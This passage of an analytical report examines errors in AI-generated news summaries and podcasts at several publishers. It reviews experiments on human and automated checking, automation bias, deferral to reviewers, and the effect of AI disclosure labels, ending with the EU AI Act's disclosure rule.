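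The union representing Post staff objected, noting that the paper corrects errors in its stories and asking why it would support a technology "held to a different, lower standard". The podcast could have had a better correction system than the newspaper. It is available only to registered users, so the Post could record which script each person heard and begin their next episode with a correction. That correction would go to exactly the people who had heard the error, whereas a printed one reaches whoever happens to read it. Apple gave up this option to protect its users' privacy, but a publisher that already tracks people's reading history still has it.

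The Post was still experimenting with personalised podcasts in May 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Behind the AI in the Newsroom* (2026), which introduces an interview with the Post's chief technology officer, Vineet Khosla. The staff protests had not ended the project. Unlike Politico's journalists, the Post's staff took their complaint to colleagues and reporters, and the company remained free to disagree.

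### How the errors came to light

The cases differ most in who could notice an error and whether the company could reach the people it had misled.

| Product | Who could see an error | How errors surfaced | Could a correction reach those misled? | Main controls, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico live summaries (shared) | Anyone on the home page | Staff complained within the month | Only if they returned and found a notice | Editors' control of the tool, removal of errors, arbitration, permanent end |
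| Bloomberg article summaries (shared) | Any reader of the article | Bloomberg's own corrections, which reporters counted within three months | Only if they reopened the article | Removal by journalists, correction notices |
| Politico report builder (personalised) | The subscriber and anyone sent a copy | Staff tried their own prompts in the first months | Perhaps the subscriber, but not everyone with a copy | Beta label and source links, fixes to reported errors, arbitration, shutdown |
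| Apple news summaries (personalised) | The phone's owner | Owners shared screenshots, and publishers complained over about two months | No, Apple had no record of who saw what | Opt-in and beta label, user flags, promised clearer label, suspension, return with a warning and a choice by app category |
| Washington Post podcast (personalised) | The listener | Staff listened and complained within 48 hours | Yes, if the Post kept each user's scripts | Human tests and automated checker, beta label and advice to verify, staff flags |

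Errors in personalised products came to light quickly when the company's own staff knew the subject and used the product. The Post's journalists could recognise an invented quote because they or their colleagues had written the article. Apple's engineers lacked that knowledge of the stories behind BBC headlines, and the publishers who had it could not see the summaries on other people's phones.

A publisher could use this advantage deliberately by sending reporters the AI-written versions of their own stories. If the Post writes one script per article and uses it in many listeners' programmes, the reporter could approve the script before anyone hears it, and only the choice of stories would differ between listeners. If it writes a new script for each listener, reporters could still read a few versions and, if they found a fault, stop the story from going into more programmes.

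The companies mostly tried warnings first and withdrew the product only under outside pressure. None of them responded by having someone read every item, though that would have been practical for Bloomberg's summaries and for a slower version of Politico's.

### Successes and errors that nobody reports

Case reports rarely include the number of items a product got right. Apple's four well-known errors came from a feature that summarised alerts on a very large number of phones, so its error rate could have been high or tiny. The errors do show that the feature could make severe mistakes about real people, which a low average error rate would not have ruled out.

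Products that work without obvious problems rarely get news coverage. Gannett, a large American newspaper chain, used AI summaries similar to Bloomberg's, and Yahoo released almost the same kind of podcast in the same week as the Post. Semafor described errors in the Post's version and none in Yahoo's. Yahoo's podcast may have been better, or fewer journalists may have been listening for mistakes and willing to talk to a reporter.

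Business Insider is the clearest success in these reports, but also the smallest case. Tani reports that it had published fewer than a dozen AI-written stories by December 2025, all overseen by human editors, and that one needed a minor correction. With so few stories, the true error rate could be almost anywhere between 1% and 35%.

Openness about errors can also make a publisher look worse. Reporters could count Bloomberg's errors because Bloomberg attached notices to the articles it corrected, whereas a competitor could have replaced its faulty bullet points silently. The number of known corrections therefore depends on a publisher's honesty as well as its accuracy, and a reader comparing two publishers can't easily tell how much each contributes.

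Other cases became public through channels that many companies lack. Politico's journalists had an enforceable contract, and someone at the Post gave Semafor the test results. The Daily Beast's error almost went unreported because a magazine about the journalism industry commissioned Arana's article but never ran it. Arana then published it in a personal newsletter.

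## Experiments and field data on human and machine checkers

Politico lost its arbitration partly because it had left out human oversight. The effect of oversight depends on how many faults reviewers catch. In experiments, this varies widely with the kind of fault, the reviewer's knowledge and the on-screen help.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 Americans to check AI-generated answers to questions about three science articles, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the whole article, and another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer. The rest saw only an AI model's explanation of the answer.

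| What people saw | Average time for a right verdict | Answers accepted | Accuracy | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | 86% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 64.7% | 83% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | 81% | 40% | 2% |

The last two columns follow from the published accuracy and acceptance figures, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. People with the AI explanation were nearly twice as fast as those with the article, but they caught only about 40% of the wrong answers. They were still 81% accurate, because most answers were right and they accepted almost all of them. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong, the same habits would have made them 95% accurate, compared with 90% for people with the article. A publisher that ranks reviewers by accuracy could therefore prefer those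 who miss the most faults.

Participants in this experiment expected a second AI to check each answer, but the researchers had told the model to justify it. A more balanced explanation might do less harm. The researchers also planted the wrong answers, because the original AI answers had all been correct. Some of the planted answers were easy to spot, such as "Alberta, Canada" for a study in Scotland.

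The type of error can affect how many errors reviewers catch even more than the help they get. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures against tables from company reports. The figures were presented as an AI's readings of the tables, but the researchers had chosen them. People caught 82% of the errors in which a number was mistyped, for instance with two digits swapped, and about 77% of those in which it came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors in which the figure broke a definition printed at the bottom of the screen. A wrong vote count in a summary resembles the swapped digits, while a summary that reports a library's closure but not its replacement is more like the broken definition, because the reviewer has to apply a standard as well as compare two texts.

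A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. When participants had to supply a corrected value for every figure they rejected, they rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right. Newsroom reviewers face a similar temptation to approve summaries if they have to rewrite each one they reject. A button that drops a summary without requiring a rewrite would remove that temptation.

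Managers can't easily tell who is checking carefully. Beck and colleagues found that people spent about 55 seconds on a table whether or not they judged it correctly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), AI users described staying busy in a conversation without really thinking about its content, sometimes noticing this only later. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI programmer. They felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence specific to the task. An editor makes a similar mistake by checking a summary's grammar and tone without opening the article.

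### Accepting the machine's answer

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, even when other evidence contradicts it. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest measured effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

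Other studies found much less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did their usual kind of work, the effect was weak or absent. The radiologists are a clear exception, but their experiment was unusual because it followed an error-free run with a 30% error rate.

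People may also resist bad advice better if they have already formed an opinion. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made their own identification before seeing an AI's answer. Members of the public then switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. An editor could follow the same order by noting an article's main points before reading the AI summary.

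Checking medical notes is more like checking news summaries than reading mammograms is, because the doctor also compares a draft text with facts. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Six doctors edited that draft, and all but the least experienced removed the false treatment. The audit also found six omissions. Doctors who wrote the same notes by hand left those items out in 21 of 36 cases, so most of the omissions were probably unimportant.

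Review can remove many errors when there are many to find. According to *For the record*, a review of dictation tools, human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Missing facts were harder to notice than false ones because nothing on the page points to them. In simulations, doctors needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft.

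### Missing faults because they are rare

When a writing model improves, its reviewers see fewer faults and can become more likely to miss each one. Psychologists have found this *low-prevalence effect* in baggage and cancer screening.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and harmless. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51% of them. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common.

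The students' tendency to answer "harmless" was partly sensible. They knew the proportions, and if only one cell in ten is cancerous, a doubtful one is probably harmless. Leaning that way keeps the total number of mistakes down, but it is the wrong habit if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

Adding reviewers does not necessarily help. If each person has a chance p of catching a fault, and they work independently, the chance that at least two out of three catch it is

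p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each checker catches 80% of faults, a majority of three catches 90%. If each catches 49%, as the students did, a majority of three catches about 48%, slightly fewer than one person would. Epping and colleagues similarly found that a majority vote of seven students missed more cancerous cells than a single student did. Rejecting an item whenever any of the three objects would raise the catch rate to about 87%, but only if their mistakes were independent, and it would also reject every sound item that any of them flagged by mistake.

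The researchers then tested remedies on 290 users of a medical labelling app. A fifth of the images that needed labels showed cancerous cells. The app mixed in practice images with known answers and gave users immediate feedback on them. When a fifth of the practice images also showed cancerous cells, individual users missed 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the images that needed labels. When half did, users missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

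Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. When a fifth of the practice images were cancerous, pooled yes-or-no answers from nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Pooled probabilities, statistically corrected for people's tendency to estimate too low, missed about 9%, with about 3% false alarms.

The effect may be larger or smaller for news summaries than for cell images, but the first remedy is easy to copy. A publisher can add summaries with known faults to the review queue, tell reviewers after each one whether they caught the fault, and block the planted summaries from publication. If these practice items make up a third of the queue, as in the app, the reviewers' workload rises by half.

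### Norwegian reporters and their own stories

Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, asked three Norwegian news organisations what human checking costs them. None had measured it, but the regional daily Bergens Tidende could estimate it. Its reporters publish 15 to 20 of their own stories a day, and AI is not allowed to write these. AI writes a short version of each finished story, which the reporter and then an editor check.

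Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, estimates that a reporter who knows the story needs a few seconds to a couple of minutes to check the AI's short version. The editor's review adds a minute or two. Writing the short version by hand takes three to five minutes. If the editor would also review a handwritten version, the AI saves a reporter one to five minutes per story. At 20 stories a day, the newsroom saves between 20 minutes and an hour and 40 minutes.

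Vold guesses that about one summary in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or it omits what the reporter considers the main point. Vold says invented content almost never appears, and as far as the paper knows, it has never published a critical mistake this way. The estimate counts only faults that somebody noticed. If reporters catch 80% of the faults, then 12.5% of summaries are faulty at first, and 2.5% still contain a fault when they reach the editor.

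These are one editor's estimates, and Trattner discloses ties to all three organisations. Bergens Tidende and its owner, Schibsted Media, help fund Trattner's research centre, and Trattner is preparing a grant application with the local paper Fjell-Ljom.

It makes sense that reporters can check summaries of their own articles quickly. A stranger has to read the article, find the passage behind each claim and work out which facts are important enough to include. The reporter already knows all this and can notice a missing fact without looking for it.

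However, reporters have trouble catching their own mistakes. The reporter who miscounted the library vote as 7–4 would approve a summary that repeated the figure.

Doctors who edit AI-drafted replies to patients have a harder task than the reporters, even though they know their patients. A news summary condenses decisions the reporter has already made, but a reply to a patient needs a new medical judgment, and the doctor has to start again if the draft gets that wrong. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study based on 146,000 conversations, which concluded that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own.

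People who know the material sometimes still have to edit heavily. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British family doctors, 44% of the 141 who used AI to write up consultations said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the notes, and about as many said they corrected nearly every note. Some of those corrections were presumably stylistic, and about half of the doctors considered the errors minor or insignificant.

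Fjell-Ljom had more trouble with AI than Bergens Tidende, but it also gave the AI a wider range of work, including document summaries, press releases and drafts of stories. In the opinion article *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* (2026), its editor-in-chief, Liv Maren Mæhre Vold, and a colleague report invented quotes, mixed-up dates and sums, missing context, and conclusions more certain than the sources allowed. Several times, the AI included quotes in its summaries of meeting minutes that contained none. The content of these quotes was not exactly wrong, but nobody had said those words.

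At Schibsted Media, Johanna Johansson also told Trattner that "hallucinations are surprisingly common" in AI-generated content generally. Bergens Tidende's experience may differ because a model has fewer opportunities for error when it shortens one finished story, or because the reporters can spot the remaining errors. Trattner's evidence does not distinguish between these explanations.

### How an automated checker reads a summary

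An automated checker can keep up with any amount of text, provided the publisher pays for the computing. It typically works in four steps:

1. A model splits the summary into sentences or single claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. "It opens the same week" becomes "A larger library opens in the week that Elm Street library closes."
2. The program puts each claim next to the source article, or next to the passages most likely to cover it.
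3. A model labels the claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned.
4. A rule turns the labels into a decision, such as rejecting any summary with an unsupported claim.

For the summary "Elm Street library, built in 1931, closes in March as a larger one opens opposite", the checker would find support for the closure, the month and the new building, but not for the 1931 construction date. It would reject the summary under the strict rule.

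For the third step, *Averaging Bias* (2026) told its model to accept a sentence only if the source directly supported or trivially implied every claim in it, and to reject it when in doubt. Such an instruction should raise both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate.

Models differ even in the first step, listing an article's factual claims. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), six models averaged between 14 and 22 claims per article. The researchers then looked for those claims in the summaries, which is the reverse of the usual check and can reveal omissions. It would show that "Councillors vote to close Elm Street library" leaves out the new library. But every short summary leaves out most of its article, so someone still has to decide which omissions matter.

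The rule in the last step matters more as summaries get longer. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) used this kind of checker on 41,331 news summaries made by three web browsers and found 82.8% of the sentences fully supported. If a summary had five such sentences and their faults were independent, the chance that all five were supported would be 39%, so the strict rule would reject most such summaries. Under the same assumption, a checker that wrongly rejects 2% of sound sentences would reject 18% of sound ten-sentence summaries.

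Checking a summary only against its source also penalises human writers more than models. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) finds that people more often add outside facts on purpose to give context, whereas models more often invent details.

### How well automated checkers score

Researchers test checkers on summaries that people have already labelled. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a language model, lists two such tests. In one, the model judges 400 summary sentences based on CNN and Daily Mail articles. In the other, it judges 1,250 of the one-sentence summaries from the study by Maynez and colleagues. These summaries reword their articles so heavily that matching words are a poor guide to whether a summary is accurate.

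Both tests score checkers by accuracy, which has the same weakness for machines as for people. On a news feed with 5% faulty items, a checker that accepts everything is 95% accurate but catches no faults. The summaries come from systems built in 2020 or earlier, which often made cruder mistakes than current models do, so a high score may not carry over to current output.

Reporting a checker's catch rate and false-alarm rate separately is more informative than combining them. In the audit by Agnoli and colleagues, Oumi's checker, HallOumi, caught most of the unsupported health statements, but a publisher that used it as a filter would also lose nearly a quarter of its sound statements.

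Letting a model reason before it gives a verdict can make it much more accurate. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), three inexpensive models from 2025 judged 40 AI answers. They were right 55% of the time on average when they gave an immediate verdict, and 85% when they first reasoned in writing. People were right 84% of the time. When the answers came with a justification, the reasoning models rose to 91% and people slipped to 81%. With only 40 answers, differences of a few points mean little, but the jump from 55% to 85% is too large to be explained by chance. Reasoning also costs more, because the checker generates far more text for each verdict.

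### Faults that writer and checker share

A checking model may be worse at catching the writing model's errors than the errors used to test it, because the two models were often trained on much the same text and may even be the same model with different instructions. Suppose a source article says, "Lee replaced Smith as mayor after he admitted fraud." If the writing model interprets "he" as Lee, its text will accuse the wrong person, and a checker that misreads the sentence in the same way will mark the accusation as supported.

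A checker can miss many more faults in use than in a test if it tends to make the same misreadings as the AI that wrote the content. For example, a checker might catch 90% of planted errors in a test but only 20% of these shared misreadings. If 300 of 1,000 real faults are shared misreadings, and it catches 90% of the rest, it catches 60 of the 300 and 630 of the other 700, or 69% overall. It then lets through 310 faults instead of the 100 expected from the test.

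A second automated checker also helps less if it tends to miss the same faults as the first. If two checkers each caught 80% of faults and their mistakes were independent, together they would miss 40 of every 1,000 faults. If they missed exactly the same faults, they would miss 200, and the second would add cost without catching anything more.

Asking the same model again might reveal errors it makes only some of the time, but it would leave its consistent errors in place. Consistent errors made up about half of the shortfall in the tests by Kelly and colleagues.

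Self-checking can still be worthwhile, because checking one claim is a narrower task than writing a whole summary. Fjell-Ljom added a step in which the model checks the quotes in its own answer. This reduced the number of invented quotes, though the paper gives no count.

A simple text search could have caught the Washington Post's invented quotes, and it can also check numbers and dates. It doesn't interpret the text, so it can't share the writing model's misreadings. Fjell-Ljom prefers fixed rules to generative AI wherever rules are enough.

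A publisher can measure the overlap by having people find faults in a sample of its own model's output and counting how many of those faults the checker rejects. It cannot do this with planted errors or errors from another company's model.

### Why a rejection rate does not reveal what gets through

At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, a model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of roughly 200 new articles a day, and a second model checks them. Trattner reports that in October 2026 this checker rejected about one in six attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist then checks what remains, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

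A rejection rate of one in six may sound like a strict checker or a poor writing model. It is compatible with either, and also with a checker that hardly works. Suppose a system writes 10,000 items, of which 1,000 are faulty. All three of these checkers reject 1,700 items, or about one in six:

| Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Faulty items rejected | Sound items rejected | Faulty items published | Residual error rate |
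|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 800 | 900 | 200 | 2.4% |
| 50% | 13.3% | 500 | 1,200 | 500 | 6.0% |
| 17% | 17% | 170 | 1,530 | 830 | 10.0% |

In each case, the system publishes 8,300 items. The last checker rejects items at random, so the published text is as faulty as the unchecked text. The original error rate could also differ. If 1,700 items were faulty and the checker rejected all of them and nothing else, the rejection rate would be the same and no faulty items would be published.

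Systems often replace a rejected item with a new attempt. With the first checker in the table, 1,700 new attempts with the same 10% error rate would include 170 faulty ones, of which 34 would pass. The system would then have published 9,711 items, 234 of them faulty, so the residual error rate would still be 2.4%. In practice, the rate would probably rise a little, because an article that caused one faulty attempt is more likely to cause another.

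VG's figure covers headlines and search terms, not summaries, and people check the suggestions afterwards. To find the error rate among suggestions the second model accepted, the newsrooms would need people to check a sample of them.

The automated checker also gives the journalists who review items after it less practice at finding faults. The first checker in the table cuts the share of faulty items from one in ten to about one in 41. If journalists would catch 80% of faults at the old rate but only 50% at the new one, they miss 100 of the 200 remaining faults instead of 40. They would have missed 200 without the checker, so it still helps, but less than a manager would expect from multiplying the two miss rates. Simon warns that tired or hurried journalists may approve AI output because it is easier, and a long run of sound items gives them little reason to stop doing so.

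### Sending only the doubtful items to people

Many checkers can score how likely each item is to be sound. A publisher can then release the high-scoring items and send the rest to human reviewers. Researchers call this *learning to defer* when the system learns from data which cases to hand over.

If the publisher of the 10,000 items sends only the 1,500 with the lowest scores to reviewers, at four minutes each, the work takes about 14 people a day, compared with 95 for full review. If the scores are reasonably good, those 1,500 might include 600 of the 1,000 faulty items, whereas a random 1,500 would include about 150. Reviewers who catch 80% of the faults would remove 480. The other 400 faulty items would be published even if the reviewers were perfect, because their scores were too high for them to be sent for review.

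The quality of the scores can matter more than the accuracy of the writing model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same target of 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the cases from one system and 29.6% from the other, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 cases.

Handing over difficult cases also affects the people who receive them. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, first tested three methods of deferring cases to people, using chest X-rays with one rare class of image. When the methods handed over a tenth of all the images, that tenth included between 38% and 48% of the rare ones, far more than a random tenth would have. More than half of the rare images still stayed with the machine.

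The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 galaxy images that such a system had handed over. People who received a very one-sided set made more mistakes on the common type of galaxy than people with a balanced set. This is the opposite of the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss the rare type. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants expected a mixture and began to doubt themselves after a long run of the same answer. Reviewers who see almost only faulty summaries might start approving some of them for the same reason. Telling them roughly what mixture to expect might help, but the experiment did not test this.

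Deferral can also shift errors from one kind to another. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that withholding an AI's less certain predictions increased false negatives. In medicine, that means more patients with missed conditions.

The most dangerous errors in news summaries are those that a checker is unlikely to score low. These include misreadings that the checker and the writing model both make, and false statements that match their source, such as Google's premature report of a Jake Paul victory and perhaps Politico's outdated reference to Roe v. Wade.

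A publisher can guard against this by choosing items for review by subject as well as by score, so that a person reads every claim that someone has died, committed a crime or won an election, even if it scores well. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the high-scoring items, because otherwise the publisher could easily assume the system is accurate when few items are sent for review. In the example above, checking 400 of the 8,500 unread items would turn up about 19 faulty ones, giving an estimated error rate of 4.7% for that group, plus or minus two percentage points.

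## What experiments, surveys and law show about disclosure

Some faulty summaries get past every reviewer and checker, and publishers often rely on a notice to limit the harm. The notice may be an origin label, such as "Written by AI", or a reliability warning, such as the Washington Post's note that its podcast could contain errors. A publisher could also flag a single doubtful statement with a *claim warning*, such as "The article does not give the year 1931".

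An origin label reduces harm only if readers notice it, know that AI texts of this kind are often wrong, and then check the text or rely on it less. With a reliability warning, readers don't need to know anything about AI, but they still have to work out which sentence to check. With a claim warning, they only have to doubt one sentence, which a person or a program must already have found.

A publisher with an automated checker already has this information for some of its texts. The checker in the first section rejects 59 of 1,000 summaries, and 40 of those 59 are faulty. If the publisher instead released the 59 with claim warnings, 68% of the warnings would be on faulty summaries, compared with 5% if all 1,000 carried a general warning. But the ten faulty summaries that the checker missed would carry no claim warning, and readers might trust them more as a result.

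### Whether labels help readers tell true from false

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. About half saw a version ending with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". These readers rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale, about 4% of the range. They were also less interested in learning more about the policy, but their support for it was not significantly lower.

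*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages shifted people's support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this shift by 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. It also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was. More than nine in ten people who saw a label believed it, so disbelief does not explain the result.

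The wording may explain part of the difference between the two experiments, because "expert AI model" sounds like a recommendation and "ChatGPT" does not. In the British experiment, the label had less effect on people who had just read a short explanation of generative AI, so it may have less effect now that AI is more familiar than it was in 2024, when both teams collected their data.

Neither experiment compared accurate text with faulty text, and Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in their messages. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, cite an experiment by Altay and Gilardi that made this comparison with news headlines. An AI label made both true and false headlines seem less accurate. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar result from two experiments with 11,044 people, who saw political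 news posts with AI-generated images. Labels about the images made people less likely to believe the posts' claims, even when the claims were true.

A label that makes readers trust all summaries less can prevent more true beliefs than false ones. Suppose readers believe 80% of summaries, whether sound or faulty, and a label lowers this to 70%. If 50 of 1,000 summaries are faulty, the label prevents five false beliefs and 95 true ones. That could still be worthwhile if the false beliefs are about drug doses and the true ones are about football, but few publishers would choose such a label for their whole site.

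### Whether readers check the source

Readers would do better to check the source, because they could then reject the faulty summaries and keep the sound ones. Prajod and colleagues tested whether notices about AI use lead to more checking. They recruited 40 people around a research campus to read short news articles that ChatGPT had lightly edited or largely written. The articles in the first session had no notice. In the next two sessions, one group saw a one-line label giving the article's origin. The other saw a paragraph with a description of what the AI had done, a statement that a human had reviewed the article and an address for reporting errors.

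After each article, participants could use a token to see its source. They believed tokens were limited, so checking one source seemed to leave fewer tokens for others.

| Notice | Articles whose source readers checked | Trust in the article, out of 15 | Would subscribe to the outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 10.3 | 50.0% |
| One line | 41.5% | 10.4 | 43.8% |
| Detailed | 45.9% | 9.9 | 27.8% |

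Readers who saw the one-line label made about one more check for every ten articles and showed no loss of trust. Those who saw the detailed notice checked slightly more, but they trusted lifestyle articles less and subscribed less often, although the overall drop in subscriptions fell just short of statistical significance.

These results are encouraging but weak. The analysis covers only 34 people, and the session without notices always came first, so practice or tiredness may explain some of the change. When the researchers asked participants why they had checked sources, 22 mentioned interest in the topic and only four mentioned AI. The "check" showed only the logo and headline of the original story, which would not be enough to find most faults. Participants also had to decide after every article whether to check it, whereas someone reading a news site can move on without deciding.

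*Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on posts containing AI-generated media reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). The labels also reduced people's stated intention to look for more information, by 0.11 and 0.08 standard deviations. People may see little point in researching a post they already disbelieve.

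A prompt may work better if it appears just before someone acts on the text. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment by Xue and colleagues with 1,393 participants. A label prompting people to think about accuracy encouraged them to verify health claims and made them less willing to share false ones. A news site could show a similar prompt when a reader presses the share button under an AI summary.

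### General warnings and specific corrections

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested an origin label, a general warning and a specific correction on similar articles. In the first of two experiments, 603 Americans read an article, which for most of them was a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. Readers relied on the article's claims about equally whether the byline named ChatGPT or a human author, "Alex Kennedy".

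One group also saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The warning had no measurable effect on how much they relied on the article. Another group first read a longer explanation of why AI produces biased or false text. This lowered their trust in AI-generated information generally, but they relied on the article about as much as before, possibly because they lacked the knowledge to see what was wrong with it.

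The second experiment, with 620 people, used an article containing invented experts and statistics. One group then read a 77-word correction, which said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and described the main criticisms of the theory. The correction modestly reduced reliance on the article, by 0.36 standard deviations, but the article still influenced these readers. Only the group that received both an explanation beforehand and the correction afterwards showed no detectable influence from the article.

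The experiments don't firmly establish that a correction works better than an explanation of AI's weaknesses. In the second experiment, the explanation alone reduced reliance by 0.25 standard deviations. This effect was not statistically significant, but it was also not significantly smaller than the correction's effect. With about 100 people in each group, small effects could easily have gone undetected. The general warning also had little chance to work because participants, unlike people reading a summary above a news story, had no original article to check.

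A general warning may also affect readers unevenly. Spearing and colleagues cite an experiment by Kreps and colleagues in which a disclaimer made a story less credible to Democrats only if the story suited their politics, and to Republicans only if it did not suit theirs.

### What readers infer from a missing label

Putting warning labels on only some items can also make the others seem more credible, a result known as the *implied truth effect*. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), this happens even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. In *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, people who saw labels on some content rated the unlabelled content as more authentic.

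*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites an experiment in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the false claims those images illustrated, but made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images.

There is less evidence about text. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* describes a study by Jakesch and colleagues that used Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Telling readers that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. A news site with AI summaries above some of its stories is such a mixture. Wang and colleagues found that labelling an article did not make people more worried about misinformation in general, but each participant saw only one article, so the experiment could not test the effect on unlabelled articles nearby.

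### What people ask for and how they respond

Readers want to know when AI has written a text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) cites Pew surveys in which 76% of Americans considered it highly important to know this and 56% said they would have less confidence in a news article if they knew that AI had written it. In the study by Prajod and colleagues, 22 of the 34 participants preferred the detailed notice, although it was associated with the fewest subscriptions. Simon warns that what audiences say they want may not match how they respond when they get it.

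These preferences may be consistent. Labels are supposed to allow informed choices, and a reader who declines to subscribe after learning that AI wrote most of the articles has made one, even though the publisher loses a customer.

*Unspectacular Feed* cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing AI use reduced trust in whoever disclosed it, whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. This gives publishers a reason to say nothing, because an honest publisher can look worse than a competitor that uses AI secretly. Publishers may be able to limit the loss of trust by naming their sources, which helped in another experiment that Prajod and colleagues describe. In Prajod and colleagues' own study, 15 participants suggested a short label that readers could open for more detail, which might combine the advantages of the study's two notices.

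### The health warnings under Google's AI Overviews

A notice has no effect on someone who does not see it. In the study by Prajod and colleagues, six of the 40 participants missed or skipped the notice in at least one session, although it was at the top of the article and the researchers had told them to read it.

Google says its AI Overviews will tell people when it is important to seek expert advice or verify the information. But Gregory's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reports that the Guardian found no such warning when users first saw medical advice. Both statements can be true if the warning appears later, for example after the user expands the answer. If one user in five expanded it and 85% of them noticed the warning, it would reach 17% of users. It would miss everyone who took the opening lines for the whole answer, who are also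 the most likely to miss an important qualification further down.

Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at MIT, told the Guardian that disclaimers interrupt people's automatic trust and make them engage more critically. The experiments by Spearing and colleagues give reason to doubt that a standard disclaimer would do this, even if displayed prominently. Advice to see a doctor may work better than a statement that AI makes mistakes, because it gives the reader something specific to do.

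If Google puts a prominent warning on every health answer, including answers to the many harmless questions, people may stop reading it. Google could instead show the warning at the top only when the answer concerns symptoms, medicines or test results.

### What the EU requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act has required organisations to disclose when they have used AI to generate or alter text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text is exempt if it has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. Some law enforcement uses are also exempt.

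"Public interest" is a broad category that includes politics, public health, the courts, consumer safety and many economic and cultural subjects. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a newspaper website's AI summary of a human-written article about a town council's decision. In the EU, the summaries of the Elm Street library vote would therefore need a label or a review.

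The law requires a label showing the text's origin, but not a warning that the text may be wrong or an indication of which part is doubtful. In experiments, this type of label has done little to help readers separate true text from false. Helping readers find errors is only part of the label's purpose, though. The guidelines also mention preventing impersonation, fraud and manipulation, and the label may be more useful for those.

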